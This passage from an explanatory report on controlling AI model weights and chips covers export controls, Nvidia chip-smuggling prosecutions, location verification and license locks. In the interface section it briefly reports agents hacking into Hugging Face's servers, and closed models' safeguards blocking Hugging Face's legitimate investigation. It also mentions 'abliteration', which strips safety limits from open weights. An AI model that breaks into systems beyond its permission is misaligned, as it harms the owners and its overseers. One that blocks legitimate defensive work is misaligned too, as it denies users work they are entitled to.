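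The comparison is less reassuring for information. Nuclear weapon designs, much like model weights, are nonrival and easy to copy. But a design is often not enough to make a weapon, because the builder still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so the physical controls keep working after a design leaks. Sastry and colleagues conclude that a bad actor with access to the science would not seriously undermine the nonproliferation system.

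They find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights. Someone who downloads weights can skip training, the step that needs the most chips, and needs only moderate machine learning expertise to use them. This resembles receiving uranium that someone else has enriched, except that the giver loses none of their own.

Nuclear weapons experts use "breakout time" to mean the shortest time in which a country could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. For an AI model, the equivalent might be the time a developer needs to train it. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware to run the model needs only the time it takes to download them.

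Published weights, however, give access to one model but not the means to train a better one. A group without large numbers of chips can adapt R1 to its own purposes, but it has to wait for someone else to release a successor. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should put controls in place before weights become widely available. Both recommendations make sense if the main opportunity to exclude users comes before the first copy gets out.

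### Selling access without releasing the file

A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to its model through an interface, where customers send in text and receive answers. The weights are a nonrival file, but the service is rival because every answer uses some of the company's chip-hours. The company can also refuse the service to anyone.

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models this way, found users whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. With open weights, a user can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use. The user can also alter the weights to remove the model's safety limits, a technique called "abliteration".

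Exclusion through an interface has weaknesses too. Hackers or insiders can steal the weights, as Sastry and colleagues warn. Others can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. DeepSeek trained six small models on R1's answers, and a customer of a closed model could collect its answers for the same purpose. The company can forbid this in its terms and watch for customers who send unusually many requests, but it can't stop selling answers without closing the business.

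Restricting a model to an interface can also exclude legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face instead used open-weight models, which no provider could stop it from using.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter of July 2026. They acknowledged that open weights carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers have. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them. But the Hugging Face case supports their point that excluding people from a model can harm security as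 well as help it.

### The US export control on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added legal restrictions to developers' own secrecy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first of their kind.

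BIS reasoned that weights are often the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers publish many of the basic designs and much of the supporting code, and competitors can often work out the rest more easily than they can train new weights. It also argued that sending an advanced model abroad raises the risk of theft, even to a trustworthy recipient in an allied country. The rule therefore required a license to export the weights to any country.

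Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that the classification covered models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rate for a large run, that much training takes about 69 million chip-hours, or almost five months on a supercomputer with 20,000 of these chips. BIS said at the time that it did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

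The control also applied to weights that foreign developers trained on certain chips subject to US export rules. The US government based its legal claim over a nonrival good, the weights, on a rival one, the chips used to train them.

Published weights were exempt from the control, and so were closed models that had used less training compute than the most powerful published one. A company could therefore post its weights online without a license, but needed one to send them privately to a single foreign customer. Each time a developer published a larger model, the control would cover fewer closed ones. The control applied only to weights that were already being kept secret, and it could add penalties for disclosing them but could not make them secret again afterward.

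Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule formally remained in place for another year and a half. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had already been rescinded.

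Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS finally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that BIS also removed the provision on foreign-trained weights. In the same rule, BIS widened its controls on chips, including chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

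The reasons officials gave in 2025 concerned the Diffusion Rule as a whole, which also required licenses for chips worldwide. GAO quotes the Commerce Department as calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and Mondaq reports that the administration claimed the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither is an argument that weights are harder to control than chips. The history of 4E091 provides no evidence either way, because BIS knew of no model that it covered when it took effect and never enforced it afterwards.

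## Smuggled Nvidia servers: withholding and seizing chips

The US government doesn't own Nvidia's chips, so to keep them out of China it forbids anyone to send them there without a license. When someone sends them anyway, the government has to find and seize them. BIS never enforced its control on model weights, but its chip controls have been in force since 2022, and smugglers have tried hard to evade them.

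### The license rules

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced license requirements for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) sets out the rules in a BIS special agent's affidavit for a smuggling case. The rules are based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92.

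Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The H100's is about 15,800.

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell outside it, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used. A second BIS rule, released on October 25, 2023, controlled more of these chips, and Nvidia designed another one, the H20. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimeters gives it a density of only 2.9. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a license for that chip too.

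The department lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China's government then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Zhao, Wee and colleagues report in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* that a year later the H200 could legally go to China, while the H100 and the newer Blackwell chips could not. This is odd because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

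The license requirement stays with a chip after its first sale. The US claims authority over reexports, even by foreigners, so a Malaysian company that legally buys an H100 still needs American permission to send it on to China. But BIS learns about most shipments from the people who send them. Exporters must file a declaration for any shipment that needs a license or is worth at least $2,500, and they describe the goods and the buyer themselves.

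### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced his decision on the H200, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that smuggled H100s and H200s. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, had pleaded guilty in October. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, so the prosecutors' account of their role is an allegation.

The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from Hsu's plea agreement and other court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries. Hsu's company, Hao Global, had been inactive since he founded it in 2014 and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Nothing in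 the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says that its customer falsified his identity and paperwork.

Hsu's first order, in October 2024, was for $10.8 million worth of baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. He ordered 60. If every board was full, the order included 480 H100s at $22,500 each. He told Lenovo that the final user was in the United States. The boards left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong.

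In January 2025 he ordered another 300 boards, with 2,400 chips, for $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta on February 24. They could carry 256 chips, worth about $5.9 million at the order's average price.

The ring then used warehouses in the New York area. Prosecutors allege that Gong hired workers there to relabel the chips under a made-up brand, and that the export papers described the chips as ordinary parts. Investigators found five cases of relabeling. The Wire China reports that the ring exported relabeled chips to Canada, from where they probably went on to China.

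O'Neill recounts that on May 10, 2025, a logistics company representative told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Agents, one of them undercover, visited the warehouse on May 12. The next day, according to Covering Katy News, agents took away more than $30 million worth of equipment.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips, and agents seized more than $50 million in GPUs. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes the $50 million as a mix of Nvidia technology and cash. Prosecutors estimate that another $50 million worth of chips reached China. Epoch AI takes a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea deal.

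Hsu paid only $53 million of the $160 million, though O'Neill puts his purchases at $60 million or more, so most of what he paid for seems to have got out. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying agents had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas, but that sum probably includes many chips Hsu ordered and never collected. Some of the pallets bound for New Jersey came from a different vendor, so the seizure doesn't measure Hsu's losses either.

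### The Supermicro servers

The largest case by value concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager in Taiwan and a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's auditors, and later used some for a Commerce Department inspection. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme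 to divert AI servers*, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on November 2, while the sales manager remained a fugitive.

### What it takes to seize a chip

To seize a chip, agents have to know where it is. A server full of GPUs is large and heavy, but in a box on a pallet it looks like any other freight. The logistics company in New Jersey typically received orders that listed the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not their contents. Agents found the chips through an informant. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the informant acted "out of the goodness of their heart". He favors a bill in Congress that would encourage more people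 to report violations.

Inspecting the right building is not always enough. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, inspectors saw what looked like the servers they had come to check, while the real ones were in China. An inspector has to confirm that a machine is the one the company bought and that it works.

American agents have no authority to seize chips in China, even when they know where the chips are. Zhao and colleagues found nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. DNA's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* explains that they did this remotely, by matching serial numbers in Chinese filings with manufacturers' records. At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips, more than Hsu is known to have got to China.

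Outside the United States, US agents need help from local authorities. The three companies have ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center operator based in Singapore. BIS agents worked with Singapore's law enforcement when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Other governments can also act on their own. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports to China of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Cooperation depends on whether the other country considers the shipment a crime and how quickly its officials act.

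Agents have to act quickly to seize a chip, because it can leave a cooperative country within days. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. One of his orders was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million. They went to Kuala Lumpur, where exporters could send them without a license, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came too late for agents to seize the servers.

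Agents in New Jersey had what they needed to seize the chips, because the shipment was on American soil, a witness gave its location, and the agents arrived before the trucks did. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance, told The Wire China he was surprised that a ring would move its chips directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore.

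### What a seizure takes away

The smugglers thought that thieves had taken their chips and didn't realize that the government had them. On May 20, 2025, according to The Wire China, a person connected to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips. Prosecutors allege that Yuan organized a team to inspect them first. The inspectors came on May 27, and the money went to a government-controlled bank account. The next day, the smugglers arrived with three trucks and agents stopped them.

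Withholding a file gives no leverage over someone who still has a copy. Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, the Hong Kong buyer had no copy and could not use chips held in a government warehouse. At $25,000 each, $30 million buys 1,200 chips, which supply 28,800 chip-hours a day. The buyer lost all of those hours when agents took the chips. To regain that capacity, the buyer would have to buy another 1,200 chips and smuggle them past the same agents.

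Seizing a chip doesn't recover the hours that the buyer has already used. The 1,776 chips that reached China through Hsu supply 42,624 chip-hours a day. Running without a break, they could in about 66 days supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3. If agents recovered all 1,776 chips on day 67, the buyer would still have the trained model. Seizing the chips at an airport is therefore much more useful than seizing them in a data center a few months later.

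### How many chips got through

Nobody has a record of the smuggled chips, so researchers rely on cases that become public and on what sellers in China claim to have. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) warns that the data is patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined such evidence with press reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

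Epoch AI, a research institute, published a larger estimate in April 2026, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, and a Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The median number of actual chips is 466,000.

Epoch combined two estimates to reach this figure. One starts from indictments and news reports, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate channels. Epoch reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the number up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This is a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

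The estimated total depends heavily on that guess. If 130,000 of the alleged 300,000 reached China and made up a quarter of the total, the total is 520,000, close to Epoch's median of 530,000 for this method. If they made up 80 percent, the total is about 160,000, and if they made up 10 percent, it is 1.3 million. Epoch considers all three detection rates plausible.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. This gives about 700,000 chips.

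The two results are close, but the evidence behind them is weaker than the list of cases suggests. The Supermicro servers and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have put a figure on only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers that they say went to China. US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed when they confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026. The estimates are also a weak check on each other, because Epoch took its method for counting sellers from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

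Even the low end is far more chips than agents seized in Operation Gatekeeper. The Justice Department hasn't said how many they took. If the whole $50 million was hardware at $25,000 a chip, they seized 2,000 chips, or about 0.4 percent of Epoch's median. Agents would have needed 23 seizures of that size to stop a tenth as many chips as got through. There were surely other seizures, but not large enough to change the comparison much.

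### Price, delay and risk

Smuggling on this scale seriously weakens the argument that governments can withhold chips. A businessman with an empty office bought H100s from one of the world's largest computer makers, and they were on their way to Hong Kong within two months. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half.

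Defenders of the controls can reply that excludability depends on cost, and that smuggling makes chips more expensive. Epoch finds that smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the original price. One broker on its list bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. A Chinese company with a fixed budget therefore gets perhaps half to two thirds as many chips as a competitor that can buy them legally.

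Seizures explain little of that markup. If smugglers lose a share s of the chips they buy, they must charge 1/(1 − s) times what they paid to break even. Losing 1 percent of their chips raises the break-even price by only about 1 percent, and they would have to lose half to double it. Buyers must mostly be paying for scarcity and for the middlemen's trouble and risk of prison.

Smugglers do risk prison, but the risk has been modest so far. The US government had counted 17 defendants in six investigations by November 2026. Hsu faced up to 10 years. But Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips. Reselling the chips inside China is not a crime there, so the risk falls on people who buy and ship them in other countries. A year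 in prison may do little to deter a broker who stands to make $50 million on one deal.

Delays vary a lot. Hsu's first shipment went through smoothly, but most of his second order was still undelivered when agents shut down the ring four months later. Buyers of smuggled chips also have to do without support or repairs from Nvidia, which says it provides neither for restricted products.

The controls probably hold back the largest projects most. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled parts is a "nonstarter". The company has a reason to play smuggling down, because lawmakers are asking whether it has done enough to prevent it. But Heim also thinks schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or even a million GPUs that developers need for the most advanced models. Such a cluster needs matching chips, delivered together, and smugglers bring in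 mixed lots for many customers. The Supermicro case may be an exception, since hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly moved in a few weeks.

Small buyers are much harder to exclude. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 each, which a laboratory that needs a few can afford. Heim suggests that military users who run simulations on small clusters could get chips this way too. Nvidia disputes that they would want to, saying that China makes more than enough chips for military purposes.

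Epoch's figures also give a rough idea of how much computing power the controls withhold. Smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's, so China had around 9 percent of the world total. That is low for the world's second-largest economy, which has several leading AI companies. The controls can't fully explain the low share, because Beijing itself restricted H20 imports and nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. The 9 percent also leaves out chips that Chinese companies legally rent in other countries.

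## Switching a chip off after sale: the H20 dispute and Nvidia's location checks

American agents can't seize a chip that has reached China, but a lock inside the chip could in principle stop it from working. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain whether the H20, designed for the Chinese market, contained such a mechanism.

### China's questions about the H20

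The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, the same month the US government let the company resume H20 sales. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security.

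Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August it published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that chips should not have backdoors or kill switches, which are built-in controls that let someone disable a device remotely. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

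Both sides could have been telling the truth. In its statement, the regulator called the technology mature but did not describe any shutdown function found in an H20. Nvidia denied installing one, which doesn't mean it couldn't build one. Earlier that year, Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed with him. But the hardware doesn't report anything until someone writes software to use it for tracking.

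American policy gave Beijing some reason to worry. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan told officials to explore using location features on chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

The summons was not a penalty, and the fines that Geopolitechs lists for such cases are at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal security review would have been much worse. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some Chinese companies had to remove its products from their supply chains.

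By August 12, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The suspicion that the chip contained a lock gave Beijing a public reason to turn buyers away, but security may not have been the only motive. China's Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese-made chips for sensitive positions on July 21, and American officials had offended many in China by publicly describing the H20 as far from advanced.

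### Four different powers

The regulator mentioned tracking and shutdown in the same sentence, although a company may be able to track a chip without being able to shut it down. People also confuse both with refusing repairs and with slowing down an unlicensed chip.

| Power | On AI chips today | In other products |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where a chip is | Exists, as software that the operator installs | Phones that report their location |
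| Refusing updates and repairs | Exists: Nvidia says it doesn't support or repair restricted products | Proposed US limits on servicing chipmaking machines |
| Limiting performance without a valid license | An idea for later study | Subscription software that loses features when payment stops |
| Disabling the chip | Nvidia says its chips have no such function; Foster proposes a lock at start-up | Phones that their owners can lock remotely |

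Refusing service excludes a user slowly, if at all, because a GPU without a warranty runs as fast as one with it until it breaks. Updates are also files, so a customer who receives one can pass copies to others, whereas a spare part can go to only one customer.

The same power matters more for the machines that make chips, because a factory depends on a few very expensive ones. The original version of a bill called the Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Lawmakers softened the bill so that the companies would instead need American permission, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

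Nvidia fixed the H20's performance limit in the chip's design, and no license can raise it. If the limit depended on a license, someone could change the chip's speed after the sale.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, so the server can verify which chip sent it.

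Light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second in a vacuum and roughly a third slower in glass fiber, or about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d between the chip and the server is at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometers.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

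The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. To rule out China, the server has to be close enough to the chip to get a reply sooner than one could arrive from China. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in China would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a reply in 10 milliseconds easily rules China out. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

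Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two of them are 1,500 kilometers apart and each receives a reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometers of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area about 100 kilometers wide and 560 kilometers long. If network equipment adds 4 milliseconds to each reply, the radius of each circle grows by 400 kilometers and the lens becomes 900 kilometers wide.

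Measuring delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). That is precise enough to tell which side of most borders a chip is on, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city.

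The timing can be trusted only if the chip's key is secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting that key as the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method also depends on getting a reply. A chip that stops answering might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a network that blocks outside messages, so someone still has to check in person.

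Researchers have shown that delay-based checks can work on real chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) describes demonstrations on Nvidia H100s, and the Center for AI Safety also reports working prototypes. Both Dorsey and the Center support mandatory location checks. A demonstration with cooperative operators is much easier than a check on someone who wants to hide a chip.

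### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, four months after the blog post. At first it was optional software that showed customers which country each of their chips was in, according to Wccftech. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026.

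An open-source program on each server collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and number, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the service combines this data with signal delay and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is. The program can read data from the chips but can't change anything on them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If so, Nvidia can lose track of a chip or find it in the wrong country, but can't use the tool to switch the chip off.

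On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out GPUs. As Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company said the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

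Nobody outside Nvidia has checked the 100,000 figure, and Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no total to compare it with. The figure is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for the number of smuggled chips. Nvidia also gave no start date and didn't say which chips the requirement covers. TechRadar adds that the company disclosed no penalties for operators who don't comply.

The tool would probably help most with inspections. If a neocloud bought 5,000 chips and only 4,000 respond, BIS can ask to see the other 1,000. Dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case would no longer be enough to fool an inspector, because a server without a working GPU can't produce a reply signed with a real chip's key.

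But Fleet Intelligence supports this signed proof of identity, called attestation, only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, though without attestation. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in Operation Gatekeeper, so the evidence is weakest for many of the chips that smugglers are known to have moved.

The requirement also leaves out many buyers. A rule for foreign neoclouds would not have applied to Hsu's first order, for example, because he named an American user. By the time the tool shows that chips are missing, they may already be in China. Nvidia can then refuse the neocloud's next order, but the missing chips keep running. The tool also cannot show who is using a chip that has stayed where it belongs, which matters when a Chinese company rents it.

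In its 2025 blog post, Nvidia accepted optional, user-controlled tracking software and rejected controls built into the hardware. The new requirement falls between the two, because operators know about the software and install it themselves, but it has become a condition of doing business with a supplier that is hard to replace. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the software if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs.

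### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks or something similar for all exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of December 4 both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill.

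The March version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would oblige the Commerce Department, within a year of passage, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to another country. The mechanism would have to let someone reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

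Despite the name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options that the Commerce Department could choose from:

- regular audits at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay

The department could also approve other methods. The audit is probably the weakest option. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The allegations about dummy servers suggest this is a practical problem.

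The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Less than three weeks after Foster's remarks became public, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. "Untested" still seems a fair description of how well the checks work against a determined smuggler.

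The Act would not let anyone switch a chip off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that banned features that could disable a chip "without due process" and left performance limits to a later study. If a location check found an H100 in Shanghai, American officials would have no way to switch it off.

### Chips that need a license to run

To close that gap, Foster proposed rules in 2025 that would keep a chip from starting up unless it was licensed under the export controls. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

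An issuer, such as the chipmaker or a government agency, could grant a renewable license by signing a short digital message that names one chip and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and run until that date. Before then, the operator would ask for a new license, and the issuer would grant it if the chip was still where it should be.

A chip with an expiring license stops unless it receives permission to continue, whereas a chip with a kill switch runs until it receives a command to stop. Disconnecting the chip from the network therefore defeats a kill switch but not an expiring license. The issuer could exclude a smuggler by not renewing the license, even without knowing where the chip is.

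The length of the license determines how much computing power a smuggler gets first. Suppose the 1,776 chips that reached China through Hsu had received 30-day licenses just before they left. They could have run for

1,776 × 30 × 24 ≈ 1.28 million chip-hours,

less than half of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. With 90-day licenses they could have run for 3.84 million chip-hours, more than enough. One-day licenses would have cut the total to about 43,000.

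Short licenses make accidental shutdowns more likely, though. If one renewal in 10,000 fails by mistake, a cluster of 20,000 chips loses two chips at each renewal. That is two a month with 30-day licenses but about 60 a month with one-day licenses. In a large training run, one stopped chip can hold up all the others. An operator could keep spare chips, but they would not help if the issuer's system failed. With one-day licenses, an outage of little more than a day would stop every chip that depended on that system.

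Nvidia objects to a kill switch mainly on security grounds. It argues that the switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who took control of it could disable many machines at once. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

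The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a license lock mainly threatens the chip's availability. Nvidia also warns that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware, and a license rule could be just as narrow. The objection about a single point of failure is stronger, because a data center can survive the loss of one chip or one building but can't easily protect itself against a stolen signing key or a fault in the issuer's system.

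Even a perfectly secure lock would give its issuer a lot of power. The US government could refuse renewals during a trade dispute with an ally, and a chipmaker could demand higher fees for them. An American official who regretted an export license for Malaysia could shut down a data center there and cut off all its customers, including those who had done nothing wrong. A law could require a court order or a notice period, but foreign buyers would have to trust American institutions to follow it.

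Many buyers would not want a chip that someone else can turn off. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when it only suspected such a lock, and a real one would strengthen the case for Chinese chips. Buyers in friendly countries might also prefer a slower chip without a lock. The lock can no longer exclude buyers who switch to another supplier.

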